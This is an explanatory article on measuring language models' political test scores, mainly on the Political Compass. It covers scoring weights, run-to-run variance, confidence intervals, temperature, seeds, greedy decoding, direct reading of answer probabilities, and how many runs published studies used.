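# Random variation, repeated runs and confidence intervals in political test scores of language models

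## How a political test score is produced and where chance enters

In a political test of a language model, researchers give the model a questionnaire and convert its answers into a score, usually a position on a left–right axis. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software picks one. Because the pick is normally random, the same model can answer the same question differently on a second try, and its political score can change as a result. Earlier studies have mostly placed large chat models on the economic left and the libertarian side. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for the larger of the eight models they tested. A score is stronger evidence for such a placement if it would change little when the test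 is repeated.

Many of these studies use the Political Compass, a website questionnaire public since 2001. It has 62 statements, or items. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) sorts them into six topics, the largest being personal social values (18 items), the economy (14) and wider society (12). For each item the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, so a respondent with no view still has to take a side. One complete pass through the questionnaire is called a run and yields two coordinates between −10 and +10. The economic coordinate goes from left to right, and the social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

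### From one statement to a coordinate

The researcher first puts a test item, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", into a prompt, the text that the model receives. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) sent each statement in a separate request that contained only the instructions and that statement, so no earlier answer could influence a later one. They asked for a single digit from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 3 ("strongly agree"). In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) instead gave ChatGPT the whole list of items at once and shuffled the order each time.

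The model then assigns probabilities to the possible answers. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can read these directly. Debevc and colleagues took the model's raw numbers for the four answer symbols and applied the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides the result by the sum of all four exponentials, so that the probabilities add up to one. A chatbot user sees only the one answer that the software has drawn.

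Each answer carries a weight. The weights below are those that Motoki and colleagues published for the free-market item. The probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Code | Probability | Weight | Effect on the economic coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0 | 0.15 | −8 | −1.00 |
| Disagree | 1 | 0.60 | −6 | −0.75 |
| Agree | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Strongly agree | 3 | 0.05 | +2 | +0.25 |

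The weights of all the answers on an axis are then added up, and a fixed conversion turns each sum into a coordinate:

economic coordinate = weighted sum / 8 + 0.38

social coordinate = weighted sum / 19.5 + 2.41

A run whose economic weights add up to −43 therefore scores −43/8 + 0.38, or about −5.0. The two added constants only shift the scale. With them and the published weights, purely random answers average almost exactly zero on both axes.

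With the invented probabilities, a single draw most often adds −0.75 to the coordinate, but one draw in five adds nothing. Over endless draws, the item would add −0.59 on average, which is the sum of each effect multiplied by its probability. Debevc and colleagues compute this expected contribution for every item instead of drawing answers. Because the score is a plain sum, adding the expected contributions gives the average coordinate over endless runs. When a provider returns only text, researchers have to estimate that average from repeated runs.

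The shortcut works for the weights but not for the codes 0 to 3, which only label the options. A model that always answers "disagree" to the free-market item and one that alternates between "strongly disagree" and "agree" both have an average code of 1, but their average weights are −6 and −4, respectively.

The operators of the Political Compass do not publish its scoring rule, so every published set of weights is a reconstruction. Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website, fitted a linear formula to 322 of the returned scores and predicted the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points. The rule is therefore, for practical purposes, linear. In their reconstruction, 18 items count towards the economic coordinate and 43 towards the social one, with no overlap. The remaining item, on whether a free market requires restrictions on monopoly-building by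 "predator multinationals", has no weight. They tried all four options on the official site and the coordinates did not change. An earlier reconstruction had counted 17 economic and 45 social items, so small disagreements between published descriptions of the test are to be expected.

### How far one answer moves the score

Changing an answer from one extreme option to the other moves the coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic item and 0.47 for a social item. Each economic item counts for more because the economic axis has fewer than half as many items.

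Most of that movement sits in the middle of the answer scale. On the free-market item, going from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" shifts the score by 0.25, and going from "disagree" to "agree" shifts it by 0.75. A model that wavers over how strongly to disagree will therefore have a fairly steady score, while one that wavers over whether to disagree will not. ChatGPT often did the latter in the data of Motoki and colleagues, who collected 100 rounds of answers. On the item that globalisation should primarily serve humanity rather than corporations, its answers ran from 0 to 3 with a mean of 1.78. On the item that it is natural for children to keep some secrets from their parents, the answers were always 2 or 3, with a mean of 2.01. (Some of this spread may come from the shuffled order rather than from the draw.)

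Published differences between models can be smaller than the effect of one such flip. Levy Yeyati and colleagues averaged four runs per model and placed GPT-4o at −5.282 and Mistral Large at −5.346 on the English social axis, a gap of 0.064 points. On a typical social item, "disagree" and "agree" differ in weight by 5. Switching between them on one item in one of the four runs would move the average by 5 / 19.5 / 4, or 0.064 points, which is enough to close the gap. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat the order of these two models as indeterminate.

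### What purely random answers would do

A useful baseline is a respondent who ignores the statements and picks each of the four options with equal probability. The average score is then zero on both axes, but a single run will usually give a different score. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures this spread. Debevc and colleagues calculate that such a respondent's scores have a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis.

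Random answering scatters the economic coordinate more widely than the social one, with about two and a half times the variance. On the free-market item, the four equally likely effects are −1, −0.75, 0 and +0.25, with a mean of −0.375. The squared distances from that mean average 0.27, which is the item's variance. When answers are independent of one another, the variances of the items add up, so 18 economic items with an average variance of about 0.22 give 3.91. A social item such as "all authority should be questioned" has smaller effects of +0.36, +0.31, 0 and −0.10, and a variance of 0.04. The 43 social items have a slightly lower average variance, and together they give 1.54. The social axis has 2.4 times as many items, but an economic item has on average about six times the variance of a social one, because squaring the distances increases the influence of large effects.

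The standard deviation is the square root of 3.91, or almost 2 points. A model answering at random would therefore score more than two points left or right of centre in nearly a third of its runs, and someone who ran the test only once might report a moderate leaning where there was none. Some models do ignore the statements. For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, the most likely answers pointed towards the libertarian left on half of the items, as would be expected if the model ignored their content.

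Larger models vary far less than this. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested five models in three languages, and the highest economic variance among the fifteen combinations was 0.76, for GPT-3.5 in French. Eight of the fifteen were below 0.1. Four runs are too few to estimate any one of these variances precisely, but they are too far below 3.91 for the difference to be due to chance.

A score can be stable across runs and still be misleading. A model that chose "strongly disagree" for all 62 items would get the same score every time, so repeating the test would not reveal that the score came from a uniform answer. The score would be about zero on the economic axis and, by the weights of Motoki and colleagues, −4.36 on the social axis, which is the libertarian side. The social score is that far from the centre because 31 of the 43 social items are worded so that agreement counts as authoritarian.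 Debevc and colleagues print the figure as +4.36, on the authoritarian side, but the negative sign fits the wording of the items.

### Mean, standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

Suppose that five runs with the same prompt, settings and snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a model) give economic scores of −5.2, −4.6, −5.0, −5.6 and −4.6. Four quantities summarise these invented scores.

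The mean is their sum divided by five: −5.0.

The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean. The five distances are −0.2, 0.4, 0, −0.6 and 0.4, and their squares add up to 0.72. Dividing by the number of runs minus one gives the variance, 0.18, and its square root is the standard deviation, 0.42. (The "minus one" corrects for the fact that the mean comes from the same five runs and so lies a little too close to them.)

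The standard error measures how far the mean typically lies from the value that endless repetition would give. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.42/√5 = 0.19. Adding runs leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged, because the model's scores vary as much as before, but it reduces the standard error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

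A confidence interval is a range around the mean, built by a rule that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The usual rule adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error. The multiple is 1.96 with many runs but 2.78 with five, because a standard deviation estimated from five numbers is uncertain. With five runs, the interval here is −5.5 to −4.5. The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that their scores follow roughly a bell curve.

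Here, "true value" means the average score that this snapshot would reach over endless runs with this prompt and these settings. It does not describe the model's politics in a wider sense. A confidence interval for this average can be very narrow even when rewording the prompt would shift the average.

Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024, *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*) ran the Political Compass 100 times on a March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5. The mean economic score was −6.59, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The standard error is 0.078, so the 95% interval for the model's average under that prompt runs from about −6.7 to −6.4. Single runs vary by the much larger standard deviation, so one user's session could easily produce a score of −5.8 or −7.4.

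### Where the variation comes from

The standard error in these examples covers only the variation from the random draw of answers. The run-to-run variance measures this variation as the spread in scores when the prompt, settings and model snapshot stay the same. It is the only source of variation that more runs of the same kind can average away.

The software's settings come next, especially the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely answer. Settings can change the average as well as the spread. If the software always took the most likely answer to the free-market item in the table, the item would contribute −0.75 in every run instead of −0.59 on average. However, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found in its experiments that the phrasing of the prompt affected the scores, while the settings had barely any effect.

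Prompt variance is how much the expected score varies between different wordings, formats or orders of the same questionnaire. Debevc and colleagues show that the total variance of a coordinate is the variance from the draw within each prompt, averaged over all prompts, plus the variance of the expected coordinate between prompts. Repeating one prompt a thousand times therefore estimates the variance within that prompt but not the variance between prompts.

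The choice of items also affects the score. The 62 statements are one of many possible selections that could represent "economic" and "social" views, and a score may depend heavily on a few of them. Levy Yeyati and colleagues measure this effect separately from run-to-run variance. They use a bootstrap for the items, a method that draws new samples from data already collected. They warn that the resulting interval is not an ordinary confidence interval, because the Political Compass is a fixed list of items, not a random sample from a larger pool.

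Finally, the model itself may change. A product name such as ChatGPT can refer to different models in different months, so two scores taken under the same name may describe different models. Weber and colleagues used a fixed model snapshot for this reason, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues stored the exact model identifier that the provider returned with each of their 3,712 completed requests.

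## Setting the temperature and the seed

Anyone who runs a political test on a language model has to choose a temperature. This choice changes the model's average score and the spread of scores between runs, and it determines whether the seed has any effect.

### What temperature does to one answer

The raw number that a model computes for a possible next word is its logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the software applies the softmax function from the previous section, but it first divides each logit by the temperature T:

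p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / [exp(z(0)/T) + exp(z(1)/T) + exp(z(2)/T) + exp(z(3)/T)]

Here z(i) is the logit of answer i, and the four answers are coded 0 to 3. At T = 1 the division has no effect, so the draws follow the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits and favours the most likely answer more strongly, while a higher one narrows them. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software always picks the most likely word instead, which is called greedy decoding.

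Suppose the logits for an item are 0, 1, 2 and 0. At T = 1 their exponentials are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 12.11, so "agree" (code 2) has a probability of 7.39/12.11, or 0.61. The table repeats the calculation at other temperatures. The last column shows what the item would add to the economic coordinate if it had the weights of the free-market item.

| Temperature | p(0) | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | Mean answer | Standard deviation | Average effect on the coordinate |
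|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.115 | 0.853 | 0.016 | 1.87 | 0.42 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.225 | 0.610 | 0.083 | 1.69 | 0.74 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 0.157 | 0.259 | 0.427 | 0.157 | 1.58 | 0.93 | −0.31 |

The mean answer falls from 2 to 1.58 although the model and the item stay the same. A higher temperature moves probability from "agree" to the other three options, two of which lie lower on the scale. At extremely high temperatures, all four options would approach a probability of 0.25, and the item's effect would approach −0.375, the value for random answers. A high enough temperature would therefore move any model's score to the centre of the compass, where random answers land on average. A more central score at a higher temperature is thus no evidence of moderate views.

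Two studies that use different temperatures estimate different quantities, so extra runs will not remove the difference. A thousand runs at T = 0.2 give a precise estimate of the average score only at that temperature.

How much the temperature changes the mean answer depends on the gaps between the logits. If the logit for "agree" were 8 instead of 2, the mean answer would be 2.00 at T = 1 and 1.95 at T = 2. A model with such large gaps gives nearly the same score at any common setting, which may be why *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that the settings had so little effect.

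Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, found a similarly small effect in GPT-4. They asked the model to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten topics from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. On health insurance, for instance, 1 stood for a government plan and 7 for private insurance. They ran the questions ten times at each of four temperatures and compared GPT-4's placements with the average position each party's supporters gave for themselves.

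| Temperature | Standard deviation divided by mean | Democrats: GPT-4 minus survey | Republicans: GPT-4 minus survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.51 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.03 | −1.46 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 | −1.40 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.11 | −1.40 | 0.47 |

The spread grew with temperature, while the averages moved by at most 0.11 points. This result only partly applies to political self-tests. The items in this study ask where the parties stand, which models have seen a great deal of text about, and a model's answers may vary more when it is asked what it agrees with. Averaging over ten topics can also hide shifts in opposite directions.

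The same temperature can produce different spreads in different models. In a test with 20 runs at T = 1, Jeoung and colleagues asked models where the Democrats stand on government services. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time, while GPT-3.5's answers had a standard deviation of more than half their mean.

### Settings that act alongside temperature

A published temperature may not fully describe how the software drew the answers. Many programs also apply a setting called top-p, which keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With the example logits at T = 1, a top-p of 0.8 would keep "agree" and "disagree", whose probabilities add up to 0.83, and remove both "strongly" options. The mean answer would rise from 1.69 to 1.73, and the model would never answer "strongly agree", however often the tester repeated the item. A related setting,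 top-k, keeps a fixed number of words.

Default values differ between models, so a comparison "at default settings" is often a comparison at different temperatures. Jeoung and colleagues ran the two GPT models at T = 1, Gemini Pro at 0.9 and Llama 2 at 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9. Settings also differed when Debevc and colleagues let the Qwen 3 models write out an answer before choosing an option. They used the recommended values, which were T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95 with "thinking" mode on, and T = 0.7 and top-p 0.80 with it off. With thinking on, the economic coordinate was 0.33 points further left on average, and the scores varied less between prompts. Because the sampling settings changed along with the mode, Debevc and colleagues attribute these differences to the complete procedures and not to thinking alone.

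### What happens between temperature 0 and 2

Debevc and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the choice of temperature, which they varied from 0 to 2 for their four largest models. They had also instructed the models to answer as different political personas, such as a libertarian leftist or an authoritarian rightist. Their measure of "signal" is the standard deviation between the personas' average coordinates. If a test cannot distinguish a model in a Marxist role from the same model in a free-market role, it is unlikely to detect subtler differences.

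The signal fell steadily as the temperature rose, in every model and on both axes. This follows from the formula, because a higher temperature pulls all personas towards the same central point.

Total volatility, which combines the spread of answers within a prompt and the unexplained spread between prompts, stayed roughly flat across temperatures. At high temperatures most of it came from the random draw, while at low temperatures the draw contributed little and small changes to the prompt moved the score more.

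Greedy decoding can turn a model's uncertainty about an answer into sensitivity to the prompt. Suppose a model finds "disagree" and "agree" almost equally likely on the free-market item, where "disagree" adds −0.75 to the coordinate and "agree" adds 0. With one wording of the prompt, "disagree" has a logit of 2.0 and "agree" has a logit of 1.9. With a second wording, the two logits are reversed. The other two options are unlikely enough to ignore.

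At T = 1 the probability of "disagree" is 0.525 under the first wording and 0.475 under the second. Rewording the prompt therefore barely changes the expected effect on the coordinate (−0.394 and −0.356), while single draws scatter with a standard deviation of about 0.37. Greedy decoding (T = 0) always picks "disagree" under the first wording and "agree" under the second. This removes the scatter within each wording but widens the gap between the wordings from 0.04 to 0.75. The total variance over both wordings is 0.14 at either temperature. A tester who used only one wording at T = 0 would get the same answer every time and could not tell that the two answers were almost equally likely at T = 1.

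Temperature affected some models in the sweep more than others. Gemma 3's signal and noise stayed fairly constant across settings, even at T = 0. Debevc and colleagues suggest that its later training left it overconfident, which would correspond to large gaps between logits. Qwen 3's signal and noise changed much more with temperature. With greedy decoding, it was more sensitive to the prompt on the social axis than on the economic axis, the reverse of the order at T = 1.

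The steady fall in signal may not hold for every model. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, gave models short profiles that included a person's position on a left–right scale, then tested how well a classifier could tell from the models' policy choices whether that position was left or right. For Gemma 4 12B, the classifier was correct in 88% of cases at T = 0 and 74% at T = 0.7. For Ministral 3 14B, its accuracy rose from 65% to 74%. They drew only one answer per choice and tested the classifier on 347 people, so some of the change is chance, but a nine-point rise is hard to reconcile with a general rule that signal falls as temperature increases.

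### Temperature 1 or temperature 0

Debevc and colleagues recommend T = 1 for estimating a coordinate, for three reasons. The first is that this setting "maximizes the recoverable ideological signal", but their own curves show the highest signal at T = 0. The second is that T = 1 does not inflate prompt sensitivity as greedy decoding does. The third is that the noise at T = 1 has the pattern expected from the scoring rule, with more random variation on the economic axis. This match is reassuring but weak evidence, because a setting can reproduce the expected pattern without giving the best estimate.

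The second reason matters most. Testers can easily remove the variation from the random draw by repeating the run or reading the probabilities directly, but to average out prompt sensitivity they have to write and run many versions of the questionnaire. At T = 1, more of the uncertainty comes from the random draw, so more of it is easy to remove. This setting is also simple to interpret, because it leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

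The higher signal at T = 0 is a weaker argument for greedy decoding than it appears, because greedy decoding exaggerates differences between personas as well as differences between prompts. If one persona agrees with an item with a probability of 0.55 and another with 0.45, greedy decoding always gives "agree" for the first and "disagree" for the second. Still, the signal falls as temperature rises, while total volatility does not, so someone who wants only to separate personas, and who varies the prompt enough, has some reason to prefer a low temperature. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) used T = 0.01 to keep the models faithful to their assigned personas.

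Greedy decoding also makes results easier to reproduce, since another team with the same model files and software should get the same answers, or nearly the same, from a single run. It also gives each item one definite answer, which suits questions about single items. Debevc and colleagues switch to the most likely answer when they count how many of a model's answers point in the same political direction. This count does not depend on the temperature, because dividing all logits by the same number does not change their order. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, 50% of the economic answers pointed left, as expected by chance, compared with 71% in the largest.

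Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so an option with a probability of 0.99 counts the same as one that barely beats its rival. A coordinate calculated from these answers therefore doesn't reflect how sure the model was. Ordinary users may also never encounter greedy decoding. The recommended chat temperatures that Debevc and colleagues used for Gemma and Qwen lie between 0.6 and 1.

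Reproducible answers can still depend heavily on the order of the options. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia swapped the order of the two policy proposals in each question at T = 0, between 12% and 31% of the models' choices changed. They did not repeat the swap at higher temperatures, so their figures do not show that greedy decoding made the problem worse.

T = 1 is the better default for measuring an average position on the compass, and greedy decoding can supplement it for questions about individual items. Anyone who has to match an older study should use that study's temperature, even if another setting would be better.

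### Why a higher temperature does not create a population

Researchers who use language models to stand in for survey respondents may want to raise the temperature when the simulated answers look too uniform. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia compared simulated answers with records of 1,991 Chilean adults who had each chosen between two policy proposals 20 times. They gave nine open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, each person's age, sex and left–right position, and had them answer the same 20 questions at temperatures of 0, 0.2 and 0.7.

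They used the choices to build a two-dimensional map that places people with similar preferences close together. The simulated people clustered in a small part of it. In all 27 combinations of model and temperature, their positions had at most 6.2% of the variance of the real people's positions. Qwen3 32B reached that maximum at T = 0, and its share fell to 4.3% at 0.2 and 3.6% at 0.7. For Ministral 3 14B, raising the temperature increased the share from 1.5% to 4.7%. Agreement with the real person's choice changed by little more than one percentage point within each model.

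This is roughly what the formula predicts. Political differences between people are consistent, so someone who favours one redistributive policy is likely to favour the next. Temperature does not produce such patterns because it adds independent noise to each of the 20 answers. The experiment stopped at a temperature of 0.7, and each profile contained only three facts, which by itself limits how varied the simulated people could be. A richer profile might help, but these results give little reason to think that a higher temperature would.

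The spread of a model's political test scores at T = 1 describes how much the model varies between runs, not the range of opinion among the people who wrote its training texts.

### What a seed fixes

A computer draws "at random" by calculating a sequence of numbers that look random. The seed sets the starting point, so the same seed always produces the same sequence.

In the simplest method, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and compares it with the running totals of the probabilities. For the example item at T = 1, the running totals are 0.083, 0.307, 0.917 and 1. A draw of 0.40 falls between the second and third totals and gives "agree", while a draw of 0.95 gives "strongly agree". Fixing the seed repeats these draws, but changing the prompt, the temperature or the model can change the probabilities, so the same draw of 0.40 may give a different answer. A seed is of little use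 to later researchers without the software version, because another program may use the random numbers in a different order.

A tester who sets the seed to 42 for every run gets the same result each time. Measuring run-to-run variance requires a different seed for each run, and recording the seeds lets others reproduce the whole set. Choosing a seed after looking at the scores would make the measured variance unreliable.

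At T = 0 no token is drawn at random, so the seed has no effect. At very low temperatures it has little effect. Antelmi and colleagues asked six models how likely they were to endorse tweets and news passages, on a scale from 1 to 5, and repeated every question with the seeds 1, 42 and 1234. The standard deviation across the three seeds averaged about 0.018 points, and at least three quarters of the texts received identical ratings with all three seeds. If every disagreement were a one-point change in one of the three runs, this average would mean that about one text in thirty was affected.

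Their temperature of 0.01 makes such agreement almost inevitable, because dividing the logits by 0.01 multiplies every gap between them by 100. An option whose logit is only 0.05 below the highest then has odds of about 1 to 148 against the top option, compared with nearly even odds at T = 1. The check shows that few ratings were close to a tie, but not how the ratings would vary at the temperatures of ordinary chat use. When Antelmi and colleagues reworded the question and reversed the scale, the ratings of the tweets changed by 1.05 points on average.

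It also helps to check which step a published seed controlled. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia report results for 30 seeds, which set the starting point for fitting their map of preferences. They make clear that the language models' answers stayed the same throughout, but a reader who skims "robust across 30 seeds" could think the models were run 30 times.

### Why identical requests can differ at temperature 0

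Rounding in computer arithmetic sometimes makes greedy decoding give different answers to the same prompt, although in theory the answer should always be the same. When numbers are rounded, the order in which they are added can change the sum. In the standard number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds a very large number of such values, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how the software divides the work.

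On a provider's servers, the order of the calculations can also depend on other customers' requests. The server processes several requests together in a batch to save time, and the batch size can change how it splits up the calculation. As a result, the logits for the same prompt may differ slightly from one call to the next. This has no visible effect on most items, but it can change which option ranks higher when two are almost tied. Long answers are more vulnerable than single digits, because one changed word affects everything the model writes after it.

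Differences also occur when researchers run models on their own machines. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave harmful requests to four models with greedy decoding. Across five seeds, 5% to 12% of the requests received different labels ("refuse", "partial" or "comply"), although some of these changes came from the AI judge that assigned the labels.

Greedy runs are not independent observations, even if their results differ slightly. Suppose 100 greedy runs all give an economic score of −5.25. The standard deviation and standard error are both zero, and the 95% interval has no width. Dividing by the square root of 100 to get the standard error is valid only if each run adds new information, but here the last 99 repeat the first. The ten runs of GPT-4 at T = 0 are close to this case, with an average spread of 0.00.

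Now suppose the model is nearly tied between "disagree" and "agree" on the free-market item, so that the test score is sometimes −5.25 and sometimes −4.50. Requests sent in the same minute share similar server conditions and may all get the same answer. Twenty runs in the morning could all produce one score and twenty at night the other, and neither set alone would show the difference. This variation would reflect the server's workload, and the usual confidence interval formula does not apply to it.

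*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) defines two kinds of reliability that psychologists distinguish. Test–retest reliability is the stability of scores when the same instrument is given again, and parallel-forms reliability is their consistency across prompt versions with the same meaning. Greedy decoding (T = 0) produces test–retest reliability almost by construction. Identical scores from repeating one prompt at T = 0 therefore confirm how the software works, but they don't show whether the scores would hold if the prompt were reworded.

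### Reading the probabilities directly

Researchers with access to the logits can often compute the expected coordinate without sampling, as Debevc and colleagues do. Their prompt ends where the answer should begin, so the model has to process it only once. This method needs no seed, and researchers can calculate the result at any temperature from one set of stored logits.

The probabilities also give the run-to-run variance without repeated runs. For the example item at T = 1, the effects of −1, −0.75, 0 and +0.25 have a variance of 0.16 around their mean of −0.23. If each item is sent in a separate request, the item variances add up to the variance of the coordinate. Reading the probabilities directly also takes less computing time. Debevc and colleagues needed about 40 hours of GPU time for the questionnaire in 14 languages, compared with about 672 hours for an English-only version in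 which the models wrote out their answers.

The method measures only the permitted answers, so it can hide refusals. For example, a model might begin a refusal with a probability of 0.90 and give the four answer symbols probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.01. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.10, which look like the answers of a model that leans towards agreement. Software that blocks every output except the permitted numbers, a restriction Antelmi and colleagues used, also hides refusals. Reporting the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling is a simple safeguard.

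Reading the probabilities directly is also not enough when a model reasons before it answers. The probabilities of the four options then depend on the reasoning the model has just written, which is itself randomly sampled. Reading the logits after one such text removes only the randomness in choosing the final answer. To estimate the average, a tester has to generate many texts.

Direct reading can give very different coordinates from a procedure in which the model first writes a free answer and then classifies it. Debevc and colleagues compared the two. With thinking switched on, the coordinates from free answers were 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian. Without thinking, the shifts were 0.65 and 0.72 points, and the uncertainty range across models included no shift. These sizes are rough, because only 12 prompts per model were identical in both procedures. Even so,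 a directly read coordinate should not be used as an estimate of what a user of a chat product would see.

Many testers cannot read the answer probabilities directly because the provider returns only text. Some providers also return probabilities for a few of the most likely words, which is enough if all four answer options are among them. If an option is missing, the tester knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed.

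Hosted models differ in how much control they give over temperature and seed, and this can change with a new release, so the tester starts with the provider's current documentation. A short trial can confirm that a setting works. For temperature, the tester picks an item on which the model's answers vary, sends it 20 times at a low temperature and 20 times at a high one, and compares the spread. If the two sets look alike, the setting may have no effect. For the seed, the tester sends the item several times with one seed and then with several different ones. Identical answers in the first set and varied answers in the second indicate that the seed works. If the provider fixes the temperature, the runs still estimate a meaningful average, which the write-up should describe as the score under that provider's settings in that period.

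## Deciding how many runs to make and whether to report them all

The more a model's score varies between runs, the more runs a tester needs to get a precise average. Levy Yeyati and colleagues measured this variation for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large. They ran the Political Compass four times each in English, Spanish and French, at a temperature of 0.5. They asked for a digit and limited each answer to five tokens (words or word fragments), which left little room for anything else.

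On the English economic axis, the run-to-run variance ranged from 0.062 for Mistral Large to 0.483 for Qwen-2.5. A tester who wants equally precise averages for both models would need many more runs for Qwen-2.5.

### From a variance to a run count

Qwen-2.5's variance of 0.483 gives a standard deviation of 0.695 and, with four runs, a standard error of 0.348. A 95% interval from four runs extends 3.18 standard errors, or 1.11 points, on either side of the mean. With a mean of −6.28, the interval runs from −7.38 to −5.17. This places the model clearly on the economic left, but the interval is too wide to show much about how it ranks against the others. The English averages of all five models lie between −6.28 and −4.87, a narrower range than the interval.

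Rearranging the formula gives the number of runs n for a chosen margin m:

n = (1.96 × standard deviation / m)²

For Qwen-2.5 and a margin of 0.2, the result is 46.4, so the tester needs 47 runs. The table shows the same calculation for all five models on the English economic axis.

| Model | Variance over four runs | Standard deviation | Margin with four runs | Runs for ±0.2 | Runs for ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
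| Mistral Large | 0.062 | 0.249 | 0.40 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.077 | 0.277 | 0.44 | 8 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 14 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.171 | 0.414 | 0.66 | 17 | 66 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.483 | 0.695 | 1.11 | 47 | 186 |

Because the formula uses 1.96, it underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small. The correct multiple for six runs is 2.57, so six runs of Mistral Large would give a margin of 0.26. Getting below 0.2 takes nine runs. For Qwen-2.5, the same correction adds only two runs.

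The margin of error a tester needs depends on the claim. Four runs are enough to show that a model scoring near −6 is left of centre, even with Qwen-2.5's variance. A margin of 0.1 is rarely worth the extra runs, since it applies to only one wording of the questionnaire and a different wording can move the score by a point or more.

The number of runs needed also depends on the language and the temperature. For a margin of ±0.2, GPT-3.5 needs about 8 runs in English but 73 in French, where the variance of its economic score was about ten times as high. These counts are for a temperature of 0.5 and would usually be higher at 1.

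### How uncertain the variance is

Four runs give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true variance is about 0.3 to 14 times the estimate. The exact factors are 3/9.35 and 3/0.216, where 3 is the number of runs minus one and the divisors are the points that cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the chi-squared distribution, which describes how estimated variances scatter. The true number of runs could therefore be anything from 15 to 645 for Qwen-2.5, where the estimate is 47, and from 2 to 83 for Mistral Large, where the estimate is 6.

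It is not certain that Qwen-2.5 varies more than Mistral Large. Its measured variance is 7.8 times as large, but the measured variances of two models with equal true variances would differ by at least that factor about one time in eight.

A larger pilot of ten runs narrows the range for the true variance to between 0.5 and 3.3 times the estimate. The tester can then calculate how many runs the desired margin requires and make the rest. The tester should decide when to stop based on the spread of the pilot scores, not on where those scores fall on the scale, because someone who keeps adding runs until the interval excludes the midpoint will report a leaning too often.

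Another option is to pool the variances of several models. The five English variances average 0.187, which implies 18 runs for ±0.2, with a plausible range of 10 to 43. Pooling is reasonable only if the models' scores vary to a similar degree between runs.

Testers who send every statement in a separate request can estimate the variance of the economic coordinate more precisely from the same runs by adding up the variances of the 18 items. This removes the chance fluctuations that arise when several items happen to move in the same direction in one run. If four items vary equally and the rest never change, four runs analysed this way give about as precise an estimate of the variance as the total scores of 13 runs. The method fails when the model receives the whole questionnaire in one prompt, because an early answer can then influence later ones.

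### Run counts in published studies

Many early tests of ChatGPT used a single run. In *The Self-Perception and Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2024), Rutinowski, Franke and colleagues criticised this practice and gave the Political Compass ten times to the ChatGPT version of March 2023. Three of them shared the work, using different computers and networks at different times, and opened a new chat for each run. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 11 political tests ten times each to 24 chat models, for a total of 2,640 completed tests. Motoki and colleagues and Weber and colleagues collected 100 rounds, which was exceptional.

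Newer studies have not agreed on a higher number of runs. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, made ten runs of 26 models at a temperature of 0.7. Hanna and Hanna (2026), in *Stability and Political Orientation of International LLMs*, made 20 runs of 11 chatbots in French. The last column of the table lists what could have differed between runs besides the random draw.

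| Study | Models | Runs of each test | Other possible differences between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutinowski and colleagues | ChatGPT, March 2023 | 10 | Tester, computer, network and time |
| Rozado | 24 chat models, December 2023 to January 2024 | 10 | Wording placed around each item |
| Sakhawat and colleagues | 26 models available in late 2025 | 10 | None intended |
| Hanna and Hanna | 11 chatbots | 20 | Model version behind some chat websites |
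| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | 5 models in three languages | 4 | None intended |

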